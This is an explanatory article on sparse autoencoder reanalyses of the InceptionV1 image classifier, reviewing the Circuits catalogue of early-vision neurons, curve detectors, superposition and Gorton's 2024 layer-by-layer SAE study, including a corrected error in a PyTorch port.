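# Sparse autoencoder reanalyses of InceptionV1 since 2024

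## InceptionV1, superposition and sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a neural network built in 2014 by a team based mostly at Google. It sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet competition. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles that recorded what individual neurons in InceptionV1 respond to and how the connections between them produce those responses. This was an early project in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a trained network into parts that a person can understand. The researchers recognised at the time that studying individual neurons was limited because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

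Since 2024, a few researchers have reanalysed InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that find meaningful directions across many neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) started with the first five layers, which the Circuits articles had catalogued in full. Such findings bear on the older results because a catalogue can describe each neuron correctly and still miss part of what the network represents, if the network uses combinations of neurons to represent things.

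### The network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a network with 22 layers of weights that takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer turns its input into a grid of activation vectors. In the layer called mixed3b, the grid has 28 by 28 positions, each with a vector of 480 numbers. Each number belongs to a channel, which applies the same weights at every position. The Circuits articles use "neuron" for a whole channel, as does the later literature, so mixed3b has 480 neurons, and each has 784 activations per image. Every convolution ends in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

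Early vision, in the Circuits authors' usage, means the first five layers. The grid shrinks from layer to layer while the vectors grow longer.

| Layer | Grid | Neurons | Some families in the 2020 catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | Gabor, complex Gabor, low frequency, colour contrast, hatch |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
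| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | curves, high-low frequency, black and white, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | boundaries, curves, spirals, fur, eyes, small heads |

A neuron's name gives its layer and number, as in mixed3b/n/359. A direction found by a sparse autoencoder has an "f" in place of the "n", as in mixed3b/f/95.

Each layer whose name begins with "mixed" has four parallel branches that take the same input. The first applies 1×1 convolutions, which combine channels at a single position. The second applies 3×3 convolutions and the third 5×5 convolutions, which also take in neighbouring positions. The fourth takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood and then applies a 1×1 convolution. The layer joins the four outputs into one vector. In mixed3b, the 1×1 branch supplies 128 neurons, the 3×3 branch 192, the 5×5 branch 96 and the pooling branch 64, for a total of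 480. The corresponding numbers for mixed3a are 64, 128, 32 and 32.

Large filters require a lot of computation, so the designers put a bottleneck in front of them. Before the 5×5 filters of mixed3b run, a 1×1 convolution reduces the 256 channels from mixed3a to 32, which cuts the branch's weights from about 614,000 to about 85,000. The designers used several branches because some visual patterns are compact and others spread out, and they thought a layer should handle several scales in parallel. This design intuition doesn't show that each pattern ends up in the branch whose filter size suits it best, and Szegedy and colleagues themselves doubted whether the network's success owed anything to the principles that guided its construction.

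### The catalogue of early vision

The five layers contain 1,056 neurons. In 2020, Olah and his collaborators published a classification of all of them, sorted into families. They judged each neuron by the images that activated it, synthetic pictures made to activate it, its weights from the previous layer and its use in the next layer. A family might contain a dozen neurons that detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours.

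Most neurons in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at one angle and one spacing, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour borders another. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, put the number of Gabor filters at 28 out of 64. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, the two families make up 85 per cent of the layer, leaving about ten neurons uncategorised. Even the categorised neurons are untidy by the standards of later networks, and the Circuits authors guessed that this was because too little of the training signal had reached the first layer.

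Deeper layers have more families of neurons, and each family makes up a smaller share of its layer. Complex Gabor neurons appear in conv2d1. They respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark, because they take input from pairs of Gabor filters with opposite signs. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2. Mixed3a has 15 high-low frequency detectors, covered in a separate Circuits article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. These fire where fine texture on one side meets smooth or coarse texture on the other, which often marks the edge of an object. Mixed3b has more than a dozen families. The most closely studied is a set of ten curve detectors, which make up about 2 per cent of the layer.

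Layers deeper than conv2d0 also have uncategorised neurons. Dey and colleagues list an uncategorised group in conv2d1 alongside seven named families. The Circuits researchers found many neurons in mixed3b that could not be described simply in terms of edges and textures but were not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

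"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" makes only modest claims for its classification of neurons. It suggests that some families may be real and calls many others categories of convenience. A few neurons were the subject of whole articles, while others were studied for only a few minutes. Moving a neuron from one family to another would therefore refute very little. A more serious problem would be a pattern that the network represents but that no neuron in the list corresponds to.

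### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The families were meant to help researchers read circuits, which are sets of neurons in neighbouring layers together with the weights that connect them. For example, Dynamically Typed explains that the weights into a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are mostly negative and come from neurons that respond to colour, so the detector fires where colour is absent. This explanation is easy to follow if each incoming neuron responds to only one thing. If one of them responded to both green patches and hatching, its negative weight could mean "no green" or "no hatching", and the weight alone would not be enough to tell which.

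Neurons that react to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) noticed that some neurons in InceptionV1 behave this way by layer mixed4d. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) thought that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering whole networks. They also acknowledged that not every neuron is meaningful. Gorton calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis. A single polysemantic neuron makes every circuit that passes through it hard to interpret.

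Researchers proposed superposition as the explanation. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature instead of a dedicated neuron. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activation vector as a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each wᵢ is a feature's direction and each fᵢ is that feature's strength in the current input.

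Suppose two neurons, A and B, represent three features. An edge has the direction (1, 0), so it raises only A. A green patch has the direction (0, 1), so it raises only B. Hatching has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it raises both, and hatching of strength 5 produces the vector (3, 4). Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would find that A responds to edges and hatching, and that B responds to green and hatching. Both neurons would look muddled, even though each feature has its own direction.

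An edge of strength 3 that coincides with a green patch of strength 4 also produces (3, 4), so we cannot distinguish this case from hatching using the vector alone. Shi and colleagues call the general effect interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it. Interference does little harm when features are rare. If each feature is present at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair coincides at only one position in ten thousand.

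Neurons that respond to several features are not enough to establish superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation alone can produce them. For example, if two features in a two-neuron layer have the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each neuron mixes both features, even though there are exactly as many features as neurons and the directions do not overlap. Rotating the axes separates the features completely. Superposition is a stronger hypothesis, and it needs evidence that the feature directions outnumber the neurons, or at least that they overlap.

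Dey and colleagues had already studied directions in InceptionV1 in the year the catalogue appeared. They ran a million images through the network, recorded one activation vector per image from a random position, and applied independent component analysis, a standard method for splitting mixed signals into independent sources. With 16 components, it recovered all seven properties they expected in conv2d0, including the angle and spacing of Gabor filters and several colour contrasts, and the same seven in conv2d1. Because they had taken their expectations from the catalogue, the analysis could confirm the catalogue's contents but had little chance of finding features it had missed. Sixteen components in a layer of 64 neurons also cannot reveal a set of features larger than the layer. That requires a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons.

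### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. It reads an activation vector x from one position of the grid and approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation. The number of features divided by the number of neurons is the expansion factor. An encoder computes the activations, each from its own weights eᵢ and its own offset cᵢ:

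fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Besides keeping activations from going negative, the ReLU can help recover features that share a dimension. Shi and colleagues consider two rare features that share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. For example, if the first feature pushes the shared value up from zero and the second pushes it down, the sign shows which one is present, as long as they seldom occur together.

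Training adjusts the weights and directions over a great many activation vectors so as to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector x and its approximation x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases linearly with each feature's activation, and λ is the L1 coefficient. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Gorton scaled the activations by ‖dᵢ‖.

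The two neurons from before show what the penalty does. Set b to zero and let the dictionary contain the three directions for edge, green and hatching, an expansion factor of 1.5. The vector (3, 4) has at least two perfect reconstructions. Edge 3 plus green 4 costs 7λ in penalty; hatching 5 costs 5λ. Training therefore favours the explanation with hatching alone. An encoder that arrives at it could compute

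- edge = ReLU(A − B) = ReLU(3 − 4) = 0
- green = ReLU(B − 2A) = ReLU(4 − 6) = 0
- hatching = ReLU(3A + 4B − 20) = ReLU(9 + 16 − 20) = 5

and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), without error. The same encoder gives edge 5 for the vector (5, 0) and green 5 for (0, 5), as it should.

It also fails in ways that real SAEs do. Hatching at half strength produces (1.5, 2), but all three activations are zero, because the offset of −20 that keeps strong edges and green patches from registering as hatching also suppresses weak hatching. The penalty biases even the successful readings. If hatching is the only active feature, its activation f must minimise (5 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 5 − λ/2, slightly below the true strength. And when an edge and a green patch coincide at strengths 3 and 4, it wrongly reports hatching. Sparsity is an assumption about how features occur, which is one reason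 a good reconstruction is not enough to justify trusting the recovered features.

The TopK variant, also called a k-sparse autoencoder, computes a score for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty to limit the number of active features. If k = 1 and each score is the dot product of x with the feature's own direction, the scores for (3, 4) are 3 for edge, 4 for green and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for hatching. The SAE keeps the 5 and reconstructs the vector exactly. It also reconstructs the half-strength hatching correctly, since the scores are then 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The drawback is that k can't adapt to the input, so it is the same for an empty patch of sky and a crowded patch.

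Another reason to use TopK is that plain SAEs tend to accumulate dead latents, dictionary entries that rarely or never activate. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, chose the k-sparse form for InceptionV1's later layers for this reason, citing an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

A trained SAE's directions show how features and neurons are linked. The largest entry of dᵢ identifies the neuron most involved in feature i, which for hatching is B. One can also list the features that put the most weight on a given neuron, which for A are edge and hatching. Researchers mean this second kind of list when they write that an SAE splits a polysemantic neuron into several features.

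### Reading a neuron or a feature

Training an SAE yields directions without labels. To find out what a direction responds to, researchers use the same two methods that were used for neurons in Circuits.

The simpler method is to collect dataset examples, images from the training set that activate the neuron or feature. The strongest examples often look uniform even when the weaker ones do not, so a neuron can look like a clean detector if only its top ten images are examined. Gorton guards against this by dividing the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampling at random within each. Looking coherent in all ten intervals is a much harder test, though a person still has to judge what "coherent" means. Dataset examples also show only what occurs together in photographs. For example, neuron 372 in mixed3b correlates best with cats under an automatic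 labelling scheme, but it appeared to the Circuits researchers to detect whiskers pointing left.

Feature visualisation avoids the problem of co-occurrence by making the image from scratch. It starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to raise the activation of the chosen neuron or feature. Whatever appears in the result is there because it increased the activation, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* treats this as a causal link that photographs cannot supply. The method works for directions as well as neurons. Dey and colleagues optimised images until the activation vectors across the grid pointed along a chosen direction. When they optimised pixels directly, the results resembled noise, but they obtained legible pictures by building the image from wave patterns and shifting it slightly at every step.

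A single optimised picture may show only one of several things that excite a polysemantic neuron. Optimising a batch of pictures together, with a diversity term that rewards different patterns of activation, partly addresses this. If the pictures are still alike, as they are for the high-low frequency detectors, a second meaning is less likely. But the method shows what drives a neuron to an extreme, and ordinary photographs seldom do that. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert advised checking the pictures against dataset examples. The Circuits researchers compared a visualisation to a variable name in a program, which is easier to remember than a number but doesn't fully describe what the neuron does.

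None of these tools was specific to vision, and SAEs first succeeded on text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, including Olah, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, trained them on the activations of language models and obtained features that people could interpret. Gorton saw these results as an opportunity to return to InceptionV1.

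## The curve-detector neurons as described in 2020 and 2021

Gorton gave curve detectors particular attention because they are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata, Olah and their colleagues studied them for months, although they had expected to need only a week. In 2020 they described what ten neurons in mixed3b respond to, and in 2021 they explained how the earlier layers produce those responses.

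"Curve Detectors" (2020) focuses on curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether the neurons inside a network detect features a person could name. Almost everyone accepted that first-layer neurons act as edge filters, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or faces. Curves are more complex than edges and simpler than ears or faces. They are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and the curve detectors' layer, mixed3b, is close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every chain of connections back to the pixels.

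In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe curve detectors as neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. They do not count neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners, or neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral. They saw similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called their evidence across models anecdotal.

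Cammarata and colleagues defended four claims about the curve-detector neurons. Each neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that tends to accompany curves (causality). It responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures (generality). It has no meaningful second function (purity). Together, the ten neurons cover every orientation (family). The family has to cover the full 360 degrees because a curve bulges the other way after half a turn, whereas a straight line looks the same.

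### Optimised pictures and photographs

The evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire came from feature visualisation. Every picture that the researchers optimised to excite one of the neurons contained a curve, even when they added a term that rewarded variety among the pictures. This counts against polysemanticity but does not show what makes the neurons respond weakly.

The researchers studied how the curve detectors respond to photographs. Some of this work was too laborious to repeat for all ten neurons, so they concentrated on one, mixed3b/n/379, and expected the main ideas to carry over to the other nine. They looked at its value before the ReLU, which shows how close the neuron is to firing when it is silent. The average is about −200, and the neuron fires in 11 per cent of cases. For the family as a whole, the figure is about 10 per cent of image positions. When the neuron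 fires, strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

Images sampled at random from different parts of this range change gradually. The strongest activations come from curves that resemble the optimised picture. Weak activations come from imperfect curves, such as those that are too flat or slightly off in orientation. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves even further from it. The weak responses thus look like poorer versions of the strong ones, as they should if the purity claim is true.

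Many of the images that excite mixed3b/n/379 most strongly show clocks, so the researchers used attribution to find out which part of an image was responsible. If we ignore a ReLU inside the branch, the neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a. For a given photograph, the researchers multiplied each activation by its weight, dropped the signs of the products, and optimised a picture to excite the same mixed3a neurons in the same proportions. The resulting pictures showed curves, which suggests that the neuron responds to the clock's rim rather than to clocks as such.

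Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew a fixed number from each interval of 100 units of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups separated well by activation, but the neuron also fired for many images where he had seen no curve. Attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he had begun to see after-images, which made faint curves hard to judge. The researchers suggested that the neuron was better at detecting curves than he was.

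That conclusion is partly circular. An attribution picture is made up of whatever the contributing mixed3a neurons respond to, and some of those neurons detect lines and curves. The picture can explain why the neuron fired, but it is weaker evidence that the photograph contains a curve. Also, one of the researchers made all the labels, and they cover only one neuron.

Sampling equally from each interval also hides how rare strong activations are. Across the whole dataset, most images counted as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They didn't report what share of all curves the neuron detects, and instead weighted each activation level by its size. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 in 8 per cent of cases and 500 in 1 per cent. The weak cases are eight times as common, but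 they add 4 to the average activation while the strong ones add 5.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the activation of mixed3b/n/379. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves make this plausible, but 45 per cent is a large share to attribute to errors and noise if the neuron is supposed to have only one function.

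### Synthetic curves

The researchers rendered curves at many orientations and radii, recorded the neuron's response to each and plotted the results as a heat map. They used synthetic images, a method they took from visual neuroscience, because photographs aren't labeled with measurements of the curves in them.

They subtracted each neuron's average activation over the dataset from its response and divided by the standard deviation of its activations, which put all ten neurons on one scale. The best drawings reached 24 standard deviations above the average. Activations don't follow a bell curve, which would make a value that high vanishingly rare. A neuron that fires at 11 per cent of positions, with nonzero activations that follow an exponential distribution, would exceed 24 standard deviations at about two positions in a million. Such a response is still remarkable for drawings that contain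 only a simple curve.

The heat maps show rough triangles because the neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tighter curve turns further over the same length, so part of it can match the neuron's preferred orientation even when the curve as a whole is well off it. Over 60 pixels, a curve turns about 29 degrees at a radius of 120 pixels, 57 degrees at 60 and 115 degrees at 30. The neurons also respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, but only within a narrow band of orientations.

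This tolerance might mean that the neurons detect any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew corners, which consist of two straight lines. The responses formed two bands, one for each line of the corner, where that line ran along the preferred curve. The neuron responded most strongly where the bands met, where the corner most resembles the curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, and the strongest response increased with each step. This is good evidence that curvature itself matters, at least among these shapes. Drawings that varied the curve's colour and whether the shape was filled supported the claim that such details matter little.

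Tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes shifted the neurons' responses by several standard deviations, so the researchers concluded that the detectors are fragile. They suspected that less visible changes to the pixels could disrupt the responses even more. The neurons also respond to short lines that meet the curve at right angles, which the researchers called combing. They had no preferred explanation for it. Combing may exist because many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, or because it makes curve detection easier to implement.

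### Coverage of orientations

In the first test of the whole family, the researchers took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

They repeated the comparison with synthetic curves and devised a compact way to display the results, the radial tuning curve. In this plot, the angle shows the orientation of the synthetic curve, and the distance from the centre shows the neuron's response. A neuron with one preferred orientation produces a single lobe, so plotting ten neurons together produces a flower-like shape.

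These plots also show how curve detection changes from layer to layer. In conv2d2, two kinds of neuron respond to curves. One responds to several nested curves, and the other to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. Both also respond weakly to curves that bulge the opposite way, which adds a small second lobe, which the researchers called an echo, across from the first. The curve detectors in mixed3a are simpler but still have echoes, and the ten in mixed3b have none. In mixed4a, the apparent curve detectors seem to respond to particular objects. The photographs show that one of them, mixed4a/n/406, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains why it looks like a detector of upward curves that also responds at two other angles.

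The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, although the researchers claimed that the ten neurons span all orientations. The gaps are compatible with that claim if "span" means only that at least one neuron fires for every curve. In the photographs, mixed3b/n/379 appears to stop firing when a curve is roughly 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, so its responsive range is about 90 degrees wide. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, and no curve would be more than 18 degrees from the nearest neuron's preferred orientation. If all ten had ranges as wide as that of mixed3b/n/379, two neighbours could be nearly 90 degrees apart and at least one would still fire for any curve between them. A curve in the middle of such a gap would excite both neurons, but only weakly.

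The researchers partly explained the gaps by pointing to double curve detectors, neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps. But a double curve detector's activation alone isn't enough to tell which of the two curves is present, and the ten clean neurons respond only weakly in a gap. In 2024, Gorton reused the synthetic curves and radial plots and found features that peak in several of the gaps.

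Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, idealise the family further as ten rotated copies of one detector, so that rotating the image by one step passes each neuron's activation to the next neuron. They say this holds at least approximately, and they acknowledge that some families are missing rotated copies.

### How the weights produce a curve detector

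*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the layers between the input and the curve detectors produce the response to curves. Gabor filters combine into rudimentary line detectors, which combine into proper line detectors and small early curve detectors. These then combine into the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. At each step, a detector has positive weights from simpler detectors placed along its own shape and aligned with it.

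Olah and colleagues show this for the last step, from the early curves to the full ones. The full curve detectors are mostly in the branch of mixed3b that uses 5×5 filters, so each has a 5×5 grid of weights for every neuron in mixed3a. For an early curve detector of the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, with zeros or small negative weights around them. For an early detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

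Suppose the positive weights equal 2 at five positions along the curve, the opposing weights equal −1 at the same positions and the constant term is −12. A complete curve that excites the matching early detector to a strength of 3 at all five positions gives 5 × 2 × 3 − 12 = 18. A curve that covers only three of the positions gives 3 × 2 × 3 − 12 = 6. A curve that bulges the opposite way excites the opposing early detector instead and gives 5 × (−1) × 3 − 12 = −27, which the ReLU turns into zero. The same weights therefore produce strong responses to good curves, weak responses to imperfect ones and none to opposing ones, which matches the order in the photographs. This is why the researchers regarded weak responses to edges and corners as by-products of curve detection and not as a second function.

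The weights also rotate with the detector. If two neurons prefer curves a quarter turn apart, rotating one neuron's grids by a quarter turn makes them look like the other's, and the inputs shift to the early detectors that match the new orientation. Olah and colleagues demonstrate this with four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. They present the four as a teaching example, so the pattern probably looks tidier than it would across the full set of ten.

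Two simplifications affect all of these readings. First, in the 5×5 branch, the researchers multiplied the filter weights by those of the 1×1 bottleneck to obtain direct connections from the 256 neurons of mixed3a. This ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, which can cut off part of the signal. Second, they concentrated on the large weights. A neuron in this branch has 25 × 256 = 6,400 multiplied-out weights from mixed3a, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many of the smaller ones. They saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but thousands of individually negligible weights can still have a combined effect.

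### A hand-written imitation

The most demanding test of the explanation was to build curve detectors from it. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation without consulting the original weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. The researcher did not have to choose each of the network's around 50,000 parameters separately, because the weights for one orientation are largely a rotated version of those for another.

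*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written and natural networks by their responses to synthetic curves. The hand-written neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to colour and texture. The natural network handles colour and texture with additional neurons that feed into its shape detectors.

This is strong evidence that the described algorithm can detect curves, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce a working network. It is weaker evidence about everything else the original weights do. Synthetic curves vary only in the properties that the algorithm addresses, so two networks could respond alike to them and still respond differently to photographs. A closer test would delete the original weights that the explanation doesn't cover and measure how the responses to photographs change.

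Olah and colleagues also noted that the next layer combines the curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if the neurons signal curves. They concluded that curves activate these neurons and that any other stimuli that activate them are rare or have a weaker effect, but they didn't rule out an occasional second function.

### Neurons as the unit of analysis

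All of this evidence concerns single neurons, although Olah and colleagues defined features as directions in 2020. They worked with neurons because these were usually convenient and often understandable. This seemed safe for curve detectors, since the ten neurons appeared to respond only to curves.

Olah and colleagues knew that treating a neuron as a detector for one thing was less safe outside the curve detectors. One neuron in a later layer, mixed4e/n/55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They also traced a case of how this mixing appears to arise. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels below and windows above, but the next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly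 detect dogs. They took this as an example of superposition.

Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. He also asked whether there might be hidden features that no one sees because each is only a small part of many neurons.

### The claims in testable form

The case from 2020 and 2021 comes down to four claims, and different results would count against each.

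1. **The ten neurons detect curves.** Each fires for curves near one preferred orientation and has no other meaningful function. A kind of image without curves that regularly excites one of them strongly would contradict this. Weak responses to edges, corners or faint curves would not.
2. **The family covers all orientations.** In the weak version, at least one of the ten neurons fires for every curve. In the strong version, every orientation is close to some neuron's peak, and the gaps in the radial plot already count against that. A direction in mixed3b that peaks inside a gap would show that the network represents this orientation better than the ten neurons suggest.
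3. **Neurons are the right unit for studying curve detection.** If so, a dictionary with more entries than mixed3b has neurons should recover the ten detectors almost unchanged, each dominated by a single neuron, and should add no curve detectors of its own. Further curve directions spread over several neurons would count against this claim.
4. **The weights between neurons explain the computation.** Someone who knows the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes. The claim would fail if the weights that the explanation leaves out turned out to have a large effect on how the ten neurons respond to photographs.

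## Sparse autoencoders on the five early layers

Gorton trained a separate SAE on each of the five layers covered by the 2020 catalogue to find out what the catalogue might have missed. She presented the results at the ICML 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop and revised the paper that September. She called it a very early report and argued from selected examples. She had the impression that the examples reflected a general trend, but did not try to show this systematically.

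The paper claims that some SAE features are fairly easy to interpret and do not show up when researchers look at single neurons, that some new curve features fill gaps between the known curve detectors, and that some polysemantic neurons split into features with fewer meanings. Each claim is that something exists, so a few convincing examples are enough to support it, but they can't show how common it is.

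### Activations for training

Gorton ran the ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vectors at ten positions per image. The roughly 1.2 million images gave about 12 million vectors for each layer. She shuffled these and trained the SAE on 5 billion vectors, counting repeats, so it processed each one several hundred times (she gives about 500 passes). Overfitting is not an obvious worry because the SAEs are small, with fewer than 150,000 weights in the one for mixed3b.

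She sampled the ten positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Most positions in an image produce small activations, for example where the image shows only background, and she didn't want to spend most of her computing time on these. Suppose that 700 of the 784 positions in a mixed3b grid show sky and have activation vectors of length 1, while the other 84 show a bird and have vectors of length 10. Sampling in proportion to length would draw, on average, between five and six of the ten positions from the bird, whereas sampling evenly would draw about one.

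Oversampling positions with longer vectors saves computation, but it also changes the data the SAE learns from. Positions where several features coincide tend to have longer vectors, so features coincide more often in the training data than in photographs. SAEs work best when features seldom coincide, so the oversampling makes their task a little harder. It also gives less weight to faint responses. Gorton does not report a comparison with even sampling, so the size of these effects is unknown.

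### Dictionary size and sparsity

Gorton's settings differ from layer to layer. In mixed3a and mixed3b, she trained on only one branch, again to save computation. The feature counts below are each SAE's number of input neurons multiplied by its expansion factor.

| Layer | Neurons read | Expansion factor | Features | L1 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2× | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4× | 256 | 0.000005 |
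| conv2d2 | 192 | 4× | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a (3×3 branch) | 128 | 8× | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b (5×5 branch) | 96 | 8× | 768 | 0.0000035 |

Together the five dictionaries have 2,944 entries, but the SAEs cover only 544 of the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue. The study leaves out the other 512, which are all in the two mixed layers.

Gorton took parts of her method from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. Anthropic's researchers had previously fixed the length of every feature direction at 1, but now let the lengths vary and included them in the sparsity penalty. They considered this their most important change, although they had not tested every change separately. Large dictionaries trained with the earlier method often had many dead features or many near-copies of the same feature, whereas with the new method less than 1 per cent of features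 were dead at the end of training. These results come from language models, and Gorton does not give the corresponding figures for InceptionV1.

Leaving the lengths of the directions unconstrained does not make the features harder to interpret. After training, a researcher can divide each direction by its length and multiply its activation by the same number without changing the reconstruction. The product of activation and length is therefore the quantity to compare between features.

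The L1 coefficients are much smaller than Anthropic's usual value of 5, but they can't be compared directly because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the activations. If we double every activation, the squared reconstruction error quadruples while the penalty doubles, so the coefficient must also double to keep the same balance. Anthropic rescales the activations so that their average length equals the square root of the number of neurons. The Circuits researchers recorded activations in the hundreds for InceptionV1. At that scale, and with the loss as written in the previous notes, a coefficient of 0.0000035 would have no noticeable effect. Gorton presumably scaled the activations down or averaged the terms of the loss differently, but she does not specify this in her paper.

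The coefficients therefore do not show how sparse her SAEs are. The average number of features active at a position (L0) and the reconstruction error would, but the paper reports neither. When Anthropic's researchers raised the coefficient from 2 to 10 for a one-layer language model, L0 fell from about 100 to 20 and the normalised error rose from 0.03 to 0.13. They warned that losses under different coefficients are not comparable, and chose the coefficient that gave the most useful features. Gorton's choice of coefficient likewise has no independent check.

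Anthropic later confirmed that TopK and Gated SAEs balance sparsity and reconstruction clearly better than the standard L1 SAEs that Gorton used. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. A failure in Gorton's SAEs is therefore weak evidence that no SAE could do better.

### An error in the PyTorch version

The Circuits researchers ran InceptionV1 in the TensorFlow framework. Gorton used a PyTorch version that comes with Lucent, a feature-visualisation library. When she compared the two, she found small differences in local response normalisation, which reduces a channel's activation when neighbouring channels are active at the same position. These differences changed the model's behaviour significantly. She corrected them and submitted the correction to the library.

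PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* documentation gives the calculation as

b = a × (k + (α/n) Σ a′²)^(−β)

where a is the channel's activation before normalisation, b is its activation afterwards, and the sum runs over the squared activations a′² of n neighbouring channels, including the channel itself. The constants k, α and β set the strength of the effect.

Gorton doesn't specify which part of the calculation differed, but a serious error could easily arise from α. Some versions of the formula divide α by n, as PyTorch's does, and others don't. Copying an α chosen for a version without the division into PyTorch would make the normalisation too weak. With PyTorch's default values (k = 1, α = 0.0001, β = 0.75), the formula reduces five neighbouring activations of 200 to about 20 each without the division and about 60 each with it. If all five activations are 10, the results are 9.6 and 9.9. The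 mistake would make strong activations about three times too large and leave weak ones almost unchanged, so multiplying everything by a constant could not correct it. Because the normalisation takes place among the early convolutions, the error would pass into later layers.

Gorton's correction matters because the reanalysis depends on comparing neurons by number. The 2020 description of mixed3b/n/359 applies to that neuron in the original network. In a faulty copy, the neuron would have the same weights but different inputs, and a feature that seemed missing from the catalogue might exist only in the copy. The correction rules out this explanation for her results. Anyone who studied InceptionV1 through the uncorrected library would need to repeat the comparison before relying on the catalogue.

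### Features in conv2d1 and mixed3b

For each layer, Gorton shows one feature with an image optimised to activate it and photographs that activate it to different degrees, alongside the same material for the most similar neuron. The features look coherent across the range of activations, while the neurons are either only loosely related to them or respond to several things.

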